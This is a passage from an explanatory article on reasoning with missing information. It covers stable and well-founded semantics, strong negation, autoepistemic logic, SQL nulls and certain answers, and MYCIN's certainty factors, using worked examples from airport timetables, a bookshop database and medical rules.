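| p and q | None | Nothing | No |

The well-founded semantics, which Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf introduced in the same year, gives every program a single model but lets some statements be undefined. One way to compute it uses the same table, starting from the guess that nothing is true. All the "not" conditions then hold, so the result, p and q, overestimates what is true. Using this overestimate as the next guess gives an underestimate, which for this program is empty. The process repeats until the two estimates stop changing. Statements in the final underestimate are true, those missing from the final overestimate are false, and the rest are undefined. Here p and q are both undefined, because they are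 only in the overestimate. In the library program the two estimates end up the same, so nothing is undefined.

"Undefined" seems right for the game with moves in both directions. Two players could move back and forth forever, so neither position is winning, but each stable model arbitrarily makes one of them a win.

For the gates, stable models retain more information than the well-founded semantics. A cautious system would assert only what is true in both stable models. It couldn't say which gate the flight leaves from, but it could say that the flight leaves from B5 or B6. If the dispatcher added rules that passengers go to concourse B if p and also if q, the system could send them to concourse B. The well-founded semantics doesn't reason by cases, so it leaves the concourse undefined as well, which is more than the rules require it to leave undefined. But it takes much less work to compute.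 For programs without variables, the work grows only polynomially with the size of the program, while finding a stable model can require a long search.

A program's stable models can represent alternative solutions as well as uncertainty. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz regarded multiple stable models as a sign that their semantics didn't apply to the program. From 1999, researchers used them in answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem so that each stable model is a solution. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, distinguishes this practice from the older one of reading each model as a set of beliefs that a rational agent could hold. The dispatcher's program is the same under both readings, but its two models are acceptable plans if the dispatcher is choosing a gate and represent the dispatcher's uncertainty if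 the airport has already chosen one.

A statement can also be undefined because the rules are faulty, not because information is missing. Denecker and colleagues describe a system in which people pass on access to a file and can also block one another, but only if they have access themselves. Suppose the owner gives access to someone who then blocks himself. If he has access, his block takes effect, so he has none. If he has none, the block has no effect, so he has access. Collecting more facts wouldn't resolve his status, because the fault is in the policy. The well-founded semantics leaves his access undefined but still settles everybody else's. Under the stable model semantics, by contrast, a single rule of the form "p if not p" can leave a whole program with no stable model.

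### Strong negation and the railway crossing

In all the programs so far, a statement is false only when the program fails to prove it. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, considered this an important limitation because it left programs unable to deal directly with incomplete information. They added a second kind of negation, which lets a program store a negative statement as a fact or derive it by a rule. They called it classical negation, and others call it explicit or strong negation. According to *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (2019), most answer set solvers now include it. In the examples below, a minus sign marks strong negation.

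The best-known illustration comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. Schweimeier and Schroeder (2003), in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, present it as a rule that a school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. A programmer could write this in two ways:

```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
```

In the version with `not`, the bus crosses if the program can't prove that a train is coming, so it will cross when something blocks the driver's view. In the version with the minus sign, the bus crosses only if the program can prove that no train is coming.

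With both negations, a program can also respond to ignorance itself. Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014), in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*, use three rules:

```
cross  :- -train.
wait   :- train.
listen :- not train, not -train.
```

The last rule applies when the program can't prove either that a train is coming or that no train is coming. Slota and colleagues also consider what to record after a train has gone by. Adding `-train` would send the bus across, perhaps into the path of another train. The right update removes the fact `train` without adding `-train`, so the driver goes back to listening.

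The safer rule needs some way to establish `-train`, or the bus will never move. Schweimeier and Schroeder's program has a rule for this:

```
-train :- not train, wear_glasses.
```

If the driver is wearing glasses and there is no evidence of a train, the program concludes that there is no train. The failed search justifies this definite "no" only if the driver would probably have seen a train had there been one. Glasses don't help if something blocks the view, so a careful programmer would also check for that.

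A rule without such a condition, `-p :- not p`, closes the relation p completely, which amounts to Reiter's assumption for that relation alone. A programmer can write local closure in the same way. If `direct(X, Y)` stands for a direct flight from X to Y, this rule closes only the flights out of Toronto:

```
-direct(toronto, Y) :- city(Y), not direct(toronto, Y).
```

Lierler explains that when a program has a single set of conclusions, the answer to a query is "yes" if the set contains the statement, "no" if it contains its strong negation, and "unknown" if it contains neither.

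| Query | What the program derives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `direct(toronto, halifax)` | The statement | Yes |
| `direct(toronto, victoria)` | Its strong negation | No |
| `direct(halifax, vancouver)` | Neither | Unknown |

This distinction is also available to language models that pass their questions to such a solver.

"Unknown" can still result from how someone wrote a rule. Gelfond and Lifschitz compare two programs that both contain the fact `-p`. One adds the rule `q :- -p` and derives q. The other adds `p :- -q`, which is equivalent in classical logic, because if p is false then q has to be true. But the solver uses rules in one direction only, so it returns "unknown" for q even though the knowledge base contains enough information to settle the question.

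### Reasoning about one's own beliefs

In a logic program, `not q` can mean either that q is not known to be true or that q is false. Denecker and colleagues show that the same one-line program, `p :- not q` with nothing recorded about q, can require either meaning. In one story, a man has lost touch with his family after an earthquake, q means that his family is safe, and p means that he is unhappy. He is unhappy because he doesn't *know* that they are safe, even though they may be. In the other story, q means that Lincoln is alive and p means that he is dead. Here `not q` has to mean that Lincoln is not alive, since not knowing whether he is alive would not make him dead.

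Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, from 1984, makes the first meaning explicit. It adds to ordinary logic an operator L, where LP means "I believe P". The man's situation becomes ¬L safe → unhappy. To work out what a rational agent would believe given a set of premises A, Moore looked for a set of beliefs E that supports itself. E has to contain exactly the logical consequences of

A ∪ {LP : P is in E} ∪ {¬LP : P is not in E}.

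The agent reasons from the premises together with a full and accurate record of what it does and doesn't believe. "Safe" does not follow from the earthquake premise, so it is not in E, the record includes ¬L safe, and "unhappy" follows. E contains neither "safe" nor "not safe", so the man has no belief either way about whether his family is safe.

A different premise makes ignorance count as evidence. In one of Moore's examples, a person has never been told that they have no older brother but is sure of it, reasoning, "If I had an older brother, I would know." As a formula, this is P → LP. If P is not among the person's beliefs, the record includes ¬LP, and "not P" follows. Collins and colleagues described people making the same inference about oil in South America. In Moore's logic, the inference needs its own premise, so a designer can include that premise for brothers and leave it out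 for earthquakes.

Gelfond showed in 1987 that translating `not q` as ¬Lq gives the intended results for stratified programs. Stable models grew out of this work and are named after Moore's "stable expansions", which are self-supporting sets of beliefs.

### Asking the system what it knows

Moore's operator appears in an agent's premises. The computer scientist Hector Levesque put a similar one into the language of queries. In *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation* (1984), a user can ask about the world or about what the knowledge base itself knows. The operator K means "it is known that". KP is true if P holds in every state of affairs that the knowledge base allows. (MYCIN's rules could make a simpler check with a test called KNOWN.)

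Suppose that the timetable still has gates for flights 102, 205 and 310, and that the airport has announced that flight 101 will leave from B5 or B6, but not both. A supervisor wants a list of flights whose gates still need to be looked up. The query asks for every flight N such that

¬∃g K gate(N, g),

or "there is no gate g that is known to be the gate of N". The system can answer it as follows:

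1. The knowledge base allows two states of affairs. Flight 101 leaves from B5 in one and from B6 in the other, and nothing else differs.
2. Flight 102 leaves from B4 in both, so its gate is known. The same goes for flight 205 at A2 and flight 310 at gate 7.
3. For flight 101, B5 is right in only one state and B6 only in the other. Every other gate is wrong in both. There is no gate that holds in both states.
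4. The answer is flight 101.

The position of K changes a query's meaning. The answer to K ∃g gate(101, g) is "yes" because the system knows that the flight has some gate, but the answer to ∃g K gate(101, g) is "no" because the system doesn't know which gate it is. A query language without K can't express this difference. If a user asks whether the flight leaves from B5, the answer is "unknown", but if the user asks whether it is *known* to leave from B5, the answer is a definite "no".

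In principle, therefore, the system never needs to answer "unknown" to a question about its own knowledge. What it knows is just what follows from its knowledge base, so even when the knowledge base is incomplete, a failed search for a proof of P is good evidence that the system doesn't know P. But the search has to be thorough and has to end. Levesque's definition treats every logical consequence of the knowledge base as known, however long it would take to derive. A real program may stop before it finds a proof and then report that it doesn't know something its own facts and rules imply.

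## Recording missing values and answering queries over them

A logic program can leave out an unknown fact, but a row in a relational table has a field for every column, so flight 101 needs a null under "Gate". Database designers have argued since the 1970s about what a null means and what a query should return when a value it needs is null, and some would ban nulls.

### Kinds of missing value

In 1979 Codd defined the null to mean that a value exists but the database doesn't have it. This definition fits a gate that the airport has yet to announce, but not the telephone number of an employee who has no telephone. In 1986 and 1987 Codd therefore proposed replacing the null with two marks. An A-mark stands for a value that is missing but applicable, and an I-mark shows that the property does not apply. Zaniolo's *Database relations with null values* (1984) had already proposed a null that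 carries less information than either mark. A clerk could enter it without knowing whether the employee has a telephone.

Gottlob and Zicari, in *Closed World Databases Opened Through Null Values* (1988), compared these nulls and added one they called "open". The rows below come from several of their examples about the staff of a small company.

| Employee | Telephone field | What follows |
|---|---|---|
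| Smith | 5512 | Smith has the telephone 5512 |
| Black | Unknown | Black has one telephone, but its number is missing |
| Victor | Does not exist | Victor has no telephone |
| O'Brian | No information | O'Brian may or may not have a telephone |
| Zhou | Open | Zhou may have no telephone, one or several |

The table listing Smith, Black and Victor follows the closed-world assumption, so it also implies that the company has no other employees and that Smith has no second telephone. Zaniolo's "no information" null belongs to open-world databases. O'Brian's row is in one of these, so the company may have other employees and Smith may have other telephones.

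An open null marks where an otherwise closed database may be incomplete. Suppose one row gives Smith's telephone as 5512 and a second row for Smith has "open" in the telephone field. Smith is still the only employee, but may have any number of further telephones. A row with "open" in every field opens the entire table. Both this method and Motro's apply closure locally, but Motro's marks the complete parts of a database, while Gottlob and Zicari's marks the incomplete ones.

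The wrong kind of null can add information that nobody supplied. Suppose a user who can see only the list of employees' names adds Zhou to it. The database has to fill in the telephone field itself, and most commercial systems of the time had only the "unknown" null. That null would imply that Zhou has exactly one telephone. The "no information" null has the opposite fault, because it can't record that Black has a telephone. Gottlob and Zicari described their scheme as work in progress and left several problems unsolved, including how to extend all the usual database operations to the three nulls.

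SQL, the standard language for relational databases, has one null for every kind of missing value, while Wikidata has two markers. Black, Victor and Zhou would therefore all have the same entry in SQL. A designer who wants to record why a value is missing has to add another column.

A null can also hold partial knowledge, although SQL's null can't. Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (1984), gave nulls labels. In their table of courses, the teacher of the databases course is *x* on both Monday and Thursday, which means the same unknown person teaches it both days. They also attached conditions to rows. A table can record that nails come from either Smith in London or Brown in New York, but not both, by using one row that holds if *x* is Smith and another that holds if *x* is not Smith. A timetable could record in the same way that flight 101 leaves from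 gate B5 or B6.

### Three-valued logic in SQL

A query language needs a rule for comparing a null with something else. SQL gives any such comparison a third truth value, "unknown". The condition `gate = 'B4'` is true for flight 102, false for flight 205 and unknown for flight 101. SQL combines the results using the mathematician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic.

| *p* | not *p* | *p* and true | *p* and unknown | *p* and false | *p* or true | *p* or unknown | *p* or false |
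|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | unknown | false | true | true | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | false | true | unknown | unknown |
| false | true | false | false | false | true | unknown | false |

The table is easy to reconstruct by counting true as 1, unknown as ½ and false as 0. "And" then takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the number from 1. Most entries match common sense. For instance, "false and unknown" is false because the whole statement is false whether the unknown part turns out to be true or false.

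The weakness of the rules is that they use only the truth values of the parts, not their meanings. If *p* is unknown, the rules also label "*p* or not *p*" unknown, although it is true whether *p* is true or false.

SQL also handles the third value differently in different places, as Libkin and Peterfreund point out in *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* (2023). A query returns only the rows for which the condition in its WHERE clause is true, so "unknown" has the same effect as "false". But a constraint, such as a rule that salaries must be positive, rejects a row only if the condition is false, so a null salary passes and "unknown" has the same effect as "true". When SQL groups rows, it treats all nulls as equal, although comparing one null with another otherwise gives "unknown".

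### One missing entry in a database of orders

A single null can make SQL queries return wrong answers. *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* (Guagliardo and Libkin, 2017) uses the example of a bookshop with three orders, Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3, and two customers, John (Cust1) and Mary (Cust2). The Payments table has two rows, which record that John paid for Ord1 and Mary paid for Ord2. Guagliardo and Libkin then replace "Ord2" in this table with a null, so the database still records that Mary paid for something, but not which order.

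Three queries give the results below. The last column lists the certain answers, which are correct whatever the missing value turns out to be.

| Query | Complete data | With the null | Certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which orders are unpaid? | Ord3 | None | None |
| Which customers have no paid order? | None | Cust2 | None |
| Who made a payment for Ord2 or for something other than Ord2? | Cust1, Cust2 | Cust1 | Cust1, Cust2 |

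In SQL, the condition for an unpaid order is `order_id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM Payments)`. The inner query now returns Ord1 and a null. To test Ord3, SQL compares it with both. Ord3 doesn't equal Ord1, but whether it equals the null is unknown, so both "Ord3 is in the list" and its negation are unknown, and SQL drops Ord3. It drops Ord2 for the same reason. The empty result is defensible because nobody can tell from the data which of these two orders is unpaid. But a manager could easily take it to mean that customers have paid for everything, which is wrong because two payments can't cover three orders.

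The query about customers goes wrong more seriously. It keeps a customer if an inner search finds no payment by that customer for an order in the Orders table. Mary has made a payment, but it is unknown whether its order number matches any order. The inner WHERE clause therefore drops the payment, the search finds nothing, and SQL reports Mary as a customer who has never paid for an order.

*SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers* (Libkin, 2015) traces such false answers to a mixture of two logics. SQL evaluates a condition using three truth values, but the inner query returns only the rows for which the condition is true, which merges "unknown" with "false". A surrounding NOT then turns both into "true". If SQL had kept "unknown" separate, the NOT would have left it unknown and the result would not have included Mary.

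The last query omits Mary because SQL can evaluate "*p* or not *p*" as unknown. Her payment either was for Ord2 or was not, so she belongs in the answer either way, but SQL evaluates each half of the condition separately and gets "unknown" for both.

### Certain and possible answers

The standard behind these judgments is to consider every way of filling in the nulls. Let W(D) be the set of complete databases that result from putting some ordinary value in place of each null in a database D. The certain answers to a query Q are the rows that Q returns in all of them:

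cert(Q, D) = ⋂ {Q(D′) : D′ is in W(D)}.

A certain answer to a query is a row that the query returns in every complete database the incomplete one could represent, and a possible answer is a row that it returns in at least one of them. The idea of certain answers dates from the late 1970s, and Imieliński and Lipski built their theory around it. They required that a database with nulls never lead to an incorrect conclusion, and that users be able to get every correct conclusion their query language can express.

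For the bookshop, there are four kinds of case to consider.

| Mary's payment was for | Unpaid orders | Customers with no paid order |
|---|---|---|
| Ord1 | Ord2, Ord3 | None |
| Ord2 | Ord3 | None |
| Ord3 | Ord2 | None |
| An order not in the table | Ord2, Ord3 | Mary |

No order is in all four lists of unpaid orders, so the query has no certain answer. Its possible answers are Ord2 and Ord3. Every list has at least one order, so it is certain that some order is unpaid, but not which one. Levesque's operator K expresses the same difference between knowing that a flight has a gate and knowing which gate it has.

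Mary is a possible answer to the other query only because of the last case. Most databases would require every payment to be for an order in the Orders table, but the definition of W(D) ignores such rules, as Guagliardo and Libkin acknowledge. If the rule is enforced, the last case is impossible and SQL's answer is wrong in all the others.

Under the original definition of certain answers, a query can omit a whole row because one value is missing. If a user asks for every flight and its gate, the result leaves out flight 101, because no single gate goes with it in every case. Libkin uses a broader definition, under which a row may contain nulls if the query returns the filled-in row whatever values replace them. The user then gets flight 101 with an empty gate.

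W(D) also assumes that only values are missing, not rows. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this closed-world reading with an open-world one, in which the real database may contain further rows. Under the open-world reading, we could not be certain that Ord3 is unpaid even in the version of the bookshop data with no missing values, because its payment might never have been entered. A query containing "not" rarely has certain answers unless some part of the data is complete.

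Some researchers have tried to replace certainty with probability. Console and colleagues describe "almost certainly true" answers, which are correct with probability 1 when the missing values are chosen at random from an unlimited set. These are much easier to compute than certain answers, but they would be misleading in the bookshop. If Mary's missing order number is chosen this way, the chance that it is Ord2 is zero, so Ord2 counts as almost certainly unpaid. But a real payment is far more likely to be for one of the shop's three orders than for a random number.

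### Why certain answers are hard to compute

Checking every possible way to fill in the nulls is impractical when a database has more than a few of them. If 50 fields are empty and each has only two possible values, there are 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion. For some queries, there is probably no method much faster than checking them all.

Checking whether an answer is certain can be hard, as an airport version of a standard argument shows. Suppose every gate in a timetable is null, and a second table lists pairs of flights that must not share a gate. A user asks whether some listed pair shares a gate or some flight uses a gate other than 1, 2 or 3. "Yes" is certain exactly when every way of assigning flights to those three gates puts some listed pair at the same gate. Anyone who finds an assignment that keeps all the listed pairs apart can quickly prove that "yes" is not certain. Proving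 that it is certain means ruling out every assignment, and computer scientists know of no method that always does this quickly.

Computing certain answers is coNP-hard, even if the query stays the same and only the data change. The class coNP contains problems in which one counterexample is enough to establish "no", and a fast general method for computing certain answers would also solve every other problem in that class quickly. Imieliński and Lipski noticed a similar difficulty within a single row. To decide whether a row of nulls is sure to meet a complicated condition, a program has to test whether a logical formula is always true, which can take exponential time in the length of the formula.

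SQL makes each comparison once and records "unknown" if there is a null, without trying the values the null could stand for. For a fixed query, this puts its work in AC⁰, a class of problems that computers can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps. Mathematicians have proved that some quite simple problems are outside AC⁰, so SQL's method can't compute the certain answers to every query.

The difficulty disappears for queries without negation (NOT, "not equal to" or the subtraction of one table from another). A program can answer these queries by treating each labelled null as an ordinary value that equals only itself. This gives exactly the certain answers, including those that contain nulls. SQL's own method may miss some correct answers to these queries, but it never returns a false one, so a person who asks which customers paid for Ord1 can trust every name in the result.

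### A repair with two lists

Guagliardo and Libkin looked for a compromise that a real database could run. Their method rewrites a query Q as two queries, Q⁺ and Q?. Q⁺ returns only certain answers but may miss some, while Q? covers every possible answer but may also return rows that are not possible.

Libkin's first attempt instead paired the certain answers with rows that were certainly *not* answers. The theory was sound, but to list the rows certainly absent from a table, the computer had to generate combinations of all the values in the database. Some queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer than 1,000 rows. The newer method needs only the rows that might be present, which are much easier to find.

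The two queries follow from a few rules:

1. For a stored table, both lists are the table itself.
2. For a condition such as A = B, the certain list keeps a row if both fields have values and the values are equal. The possible list also keeps a row if either field is null.
3. For rows that are in X but not in Y, the certain list starts with the rows that are certainly in X and removes any that could match a possible row of Y. The possible list starts with the possible rows of X and removes only those that are certainly in Y.

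Two rows could match if some choice of values for their nulls makes them identical. The row (null, 2) could match (3, null), since both could be (3, 2), but it could not match (3, 4).

Rule 3 switches between the lists whenever a query contains a negation. This prevents SQL's mistake, because a row that might be in Y no longer counts as absent from it. In the query about customers with no paid order, the rewritten inner search uses the condition `P.order_id = O.order_id OR P.order_id IS NULL`. Mary's payment now counts as a possible match, so the inner search is no longer empty and she drops out of the result.

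For the unpaid orders, the certain list is correctly empty, and the possible list contains Ord2 and Ord3, so the bookshop knows which two orders to check. The method does not help with the query about payments for Ord2 or something else. Mary is on the possible list, but the certain list still omits her because each half of the condition fails when the order number is null.

### How often false answers appear, and what the repair costs

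Guagliardo and Libkin tested whether false answers occur outside invented examples. They used TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates a business database of customers, orders and suppliers. They took queries with NOT EXISTS from the benchmark and added typical ones from a database textbook. The standard data have no nulls, so they replaced random values with nulls in the columns that allow them, at rates between 0.5% and 10%. They generated 100 databases for each rate and ran each query five times on each database.

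Every query Guagliardo and Libkin tried returned false answers, even when only 0.5% of the values were null. In extreme cases almost the entire result was false. These figures are minimums, because the programs that looked for false answers could detect only some of them. But Guagliardo and Libkin deliberately chose queries with negation, and nulls in real databases tend to gather in particular columns instead of being spread at random, so the experiment doesn't show what share of everyday queries return false answers.

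They measured the cost on larger databases, of 1 to 10 gigabytes. The smallest had almost nine million rows.

| Group of queries | Effect of the repair on running time |
|---|---|
| Half of the queries, the largest group | 1% to 4% longer |
| Queries whose original results were almost all false | More than 1,000 times faster on average |
| Queries that search several large tables inside NOT EXISTS | About twice as long at 1 gigabyte, four times at 10 gigabytes |

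The large gains came because the rewritten query could quickly establish that there were no certain answers and stop, while the original spent most of its time collecting false ones. The slow queries took longer because the repair adds conditions joined by "or", and database software is poor at planning searches with many such conditions.

In these tests, the repair also found every certain answer that ordinary SQL had found. But it is guaranteed only to avoid false answers, and in some artificial examples it misses all of the certain ones that SQL finds.

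Sums and averages are a larger gap. SQL leaves nulls out when it adds up a column, so a total can depend on whether it adds the columns or the rows first. In a table with two rows, (1, null) and (2, 3), adding each column and then the totals gives 3 + 3 = 6. Adding across each row first gives null for the first row, which SQL then leaves out, so the total is 5. Researchers haven't agreed on what a correct answer would be here. The repair also assumes that every null stands for an existing value, so it doesn't apply to an employee with no telephone.

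### The dispute over nulls

The database writer C. J. Date thinks designers should not allow nulls at all. In *What's Wrong with Nulls?*, a section of an O'Reilly textbook, he describes a supplier in London and a part whose city is null. A user asks for pairs in which the two cities differ or the part's city isn't Paris. The pair belongs in the answer wherever the part is, because the cities differ if it is in Paris and the second condition holds if it isn't. But SQL returns nothing. It also returns nothing for this part when the condition is `CITY = CITY`.

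Date concludes that "you can never trust the answers you get from a database with nulls," because users can't tell which of their queries the nulls have affected. This goes too far, since queries without negation never return false answers. But they can miss correct ones, as `CITY = CITY` does, and few users know which kinds of query are safe. Date also objects that a table with nulls is not a relational table at all, because the relational model defines a table as a set of rows made up of values, and a null is by definition not a value.

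Darwen (2012), in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, works out an alternative. The starting point is a table of four people in which question marks stand for missing jobs and salaries. Anne earns £100,000 and Cindy £70,000. Boris earns something, but nobody knows how much, and Devinder has no salary. Darwen replaces the salary column with three tables:

- EARNS lists Anne and Cindy with their salaries.
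- SALARY_UNK lists Boris, and a row in it means that the person earns an unknown amount.
- UNSALARIED lists Devinder, and a row in it means that the person has no salary.

Every row now records a plain fact, so ordinary two-valued logic is enough. A query can rejoin the tables for a reader, with "Salary unknown" beside Boris and "Unsalaried" beside Devinder.

This design makes the database more complex. When the jobs are split up in the same way, one table becomes seven. The database also needs rules to ensure that each person is in exactly one of the three salary tables. Under these rules, a new person can't be added one table at a time, because a row in the table of names requires a row in a salary table, and vice versa. Darwen solves this with an operation that makes several changes at once, but SQL products did not offer it. Darwen also admits that the rules are awkward to write in SQL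 and that the query for reassembling the table would probably be very slow.

Splitting the table doesn't remove the uncertainty about Boris either. Suppose a user asks who does not earn more than £80,000, and the query removes everyone whom EARNS lists with a higher salary. Boris stays in the result, although he may earn more than that. Whoever writes the query has to remember to check SALARY_UNK. Darwen's design at least makes the gap visible by giving it a table with a descriptive name.

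Codd argued for nulls because missing information is unavoidable and needs one systematic treatment. His 1985 rules for relational databases required a way to represent missing and inapplicable information that was distinct from zero or a blank and worked the same way for every type of data. Designers usually picked their own special values instead, such as 0 for a missing salary, which programs then treated as real. If Boris's salary is stored as 0, the average for Anne, Boris and Cindy is about £56,667. If it is stored as a null, SQL averages only the two known salaries and returns £85,000. Codd continued to argue for marks and against such default values in *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990).

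That argument is strong against special values but weaker against Darwen's tables, which don't use them. Darwen also found a contradiction in Codd's rules. Every table must have a primary key, and a primary key may not contain nulls. But a query that lists only the religions of a hospital's patients produces a table with one column, which has to be the key, and that column will contain nulls if the hospital doesn't know some patients' religions. Codd's two marks also required a logic with four truth values, and programmers already found three confusing.

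Libkin and Peterfreund propose keeping nulls but dropping the third truth value. A comparison with a null would be false, whereas SQL now makes it unknown and discards the row later. They proved that this would not reduce expressive power, because every query in the core of SQL has an equivalent under the two-valued rule, and vice versa, with only a modest increase in length.

Switching SQL to two truth values would prevent some mistakes. `NOT IN` and `NOT EXISTS` can currently return different results when tables contain nulls, though programmers often assume they are equivalent and textbooks present them that way. For example, table R might contain 1 and a null, and table S only a null. A query for everything in R that isn't in S returns nothing with `NOT IN` and both rows with `NOT EXISTS`. With two truth values, both forms return both rows.

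Most existing queries would return the same results under either logic. In two standard benchmarks, 120 of 121 queries did, though experienced programmers wrote them and knew what to avoid. Libkin and Peterfreund also surveyed 57 people, about four-fifths of them database practitioners. When the two logics gave different results, respondents preferred the two-valued ones by about three to one. Libkin and Peterfreund call this small survey preliminary, and it measured which results people found natural, not which were correct.

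In the bookshop example, neither Ord2 nor Ord3 equals anything in the Payments table under the two-valued rule, so the query for unpaid orders returns both. Most people would probably find that more sensible than an empty list. But Mary did pay for Ord2, and the query for customers with no paid order still returns her name. Libkin and Peterfreund regard this as a separate problem. Their proposal is meant to make queries easier to write, and a database that had to guarantee its answers would still need to rewrite those queries to return only answers that are certain.

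## Grading evidence with certainty factors

A null shows that a value is missing, but it can't record partial knowledge of what the value is. Doctors treating an infection often have only partial knowledge, because they may have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN recorded such knowledge with certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1.

### Why the designers left probability

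MYCIN's developers first planned to use ordinary probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, their later account, reports that the doctors who supplied the system's rules seldom stated them as certainties and preferred words like "suggests". Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, seemed the natural way to combine such statements.

Applying Bayes' theorem required many probabilities that nobody had measured. Medical programs of the time kept the number manageable by assuming that a patient had exactly one disease and that, once the disease was known, one symptom gave no further information about another. Heckerman notes in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that these assumptions were often inaccurate.

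A conversation with an expert gave the team another reason not to treat the weights as probabilities. One rule identified an organism as streptococcus if it was gram-positive, round and growing in chains. The expert gave this conclusion a weight of 0.7. If 0.7 were a probability, the probability that the organism was something else would have to be 0.3. But the expert refused to count the three findings as evidence of strength 0.3 against streptococcus, since all of them supported it.

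Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who published the certainty-factor method in 1975, took this as a sign that experts were not thinking in probabilities. But the expert's view is compatible with probability theory. Suppose one organism in ten is a streptococcus, and the three findings raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.7. The probability of some other organism then falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The 0.3 is left over from the doubt that existed before the findings. The expert was judging how much the evidence *changed* the probability, while the team had asked for the resulting probability.

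### Belief, disbelief and the certainty factor

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined two measures of change. Let P(h) be the probability of a hypothesis h before some evidence e arrives, and P(h|e) its probability afterwards. If the evidence raises the probability, the measure of belief is

MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

and the measure of disbelief is 0. If the evidence lowers the probability, the measure of disbelief is

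MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h),

and the measure of belief is 0. The certainty factor is the difference, CF = MB − MD.

Suppose one flight in five runs late, and a passenger's message raises the probability that flight 205 is late from 0.2 to 0.6. That increase is half the distance from 0.2 to 1, so the certainty factor is 0.5. If the departure board instead lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, it removes half the original probability, so the certainty factor is −0.5.

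This definition satisfies the streptococcus expert because the same findings can never support both a hypothesis and its negation. If the certainty factor for a hypothesis is 0.7, the factor for its negation is always −0.7.

Some of MYCIN's certainty factors came from published statistics, such as how often each cause of meningitis occurs at a given age. Rule writers chose most of the others by judgment, and the numbers reflected more than probability. One rule made the program consider the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns. Its author gave it extra weight because *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability slightly or that the rule's author was unsure whether it mattered, and nobody could tell which from the number.

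### From premises to a conclusion

Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through a rule about the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. If an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", with a factor of 0.8, that it belongs to this family. MYCIN would apply the rule like this:

1. The program looks up the stain and finds "gram-negative" with a factor of 1.
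2. It finds "rod" with a factor of 0.8. It also has some evidence that the organism is round.
3. It finds "aerobic" with a factor of 0.6.
4. Because the rule requires all three conditions, the program takes the smallest factor, 0.6, as its confidence in the premises.
5. It multiplies this by the rule's own factor. The conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Suppose another rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. To combine two positive factors X and Y, MYCIN uses

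X + Y(1 − X).

The result is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. Each new piece of evidence covers part of the remaining distance to 1, so the total never exceeds 1. Applying the rules in a different order gives the same result.

The combined factor approaches 1 quickly when many rules agree. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each produce 0.97. The result also depends on how an author divides the rules. Suppose any of three findings supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.5, and a patient has all three. If the author writes one rule with the findings joined by "or", MYCIN uses the largest of their factors, so the conclusion gets 0.5. If the author writes three separate rules, the conclusion gets 0.875. The team knew about both problems but didn't change the program, because neither had caused serious trouble in practice.

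### The formula for conflicting evidence

MYCIN originally kept separate totals of belief and disbelief for each hypothesis and subtracted disbelief from belief to get the certainty factor. If eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 supported a hypothesis, its belief total would be about 0.999. A single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would then reduce the certainty factor to 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one such rule could cancel any amount of support. The team found that this occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions.

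Bill van Melle replaced the subtraction in about 1977. When X and Y have opposite signs, the revised formula is

(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)).

In the example, the result is now 0.199 / 0.2, or just over 0.99. When the evidence for and against is nearly equal, the result is still close to zero. For instance, factors of 0.55 and −0.5 combine to 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The formula for factors of the same sign did not change.

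The revision also let MYCIN store one number for each hypothesis instead of two. But a stored 0 could now result from no evidence or from equally strong evidence for and against the hypothesis. (The team later studied Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates these cases, but did not build it into MYCIN.) If one rule proves a hypothesis and another disproves it, the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero.

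### How MYCIN tested its own knowledge

A MYCIN rule could have the program's own lack of knowledge as a condition. One version of the Enterobacteriaceae rule applied only if the program had not already identified the organism with certainty. Shortliffe describes a set of tests for such checks, including these five.

| Test | What it checks | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| KNOWN | The program knows the organism's identity, whatever it is | The best-supported identity has a factor above 0.2 |
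| NOTKNOWN | The program does not know the identity | The best-supported identity has a factor of 0.2 or less |
| SAME | The organism is a streptococcus | "Streptococcus" has a factor above 0.2 |
| NOTSAME | The program has not established that it is a streptococcus | "Streptococcus" has a factor of 0.2 or less |
| THOUGHTNOT | There is evidence that it is not a streptococcus | "Streptococcus" has a factor below −0.2 |

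NOTSAME and THOUGHTNOT differ much as negation as failure and strong negation do. If the program has no evidence about streptococcus, the factor is 0. NOTSAME then succeeds because streptococcus has not been established, but THOUGHTNOT fails because it requires evidence against streptococcus. For a yes-or-no question, KNOWN also succeeds when there is strong negative evidence, since a factor of −0.9 for "yes" is equivalent to 0.9 for "no".

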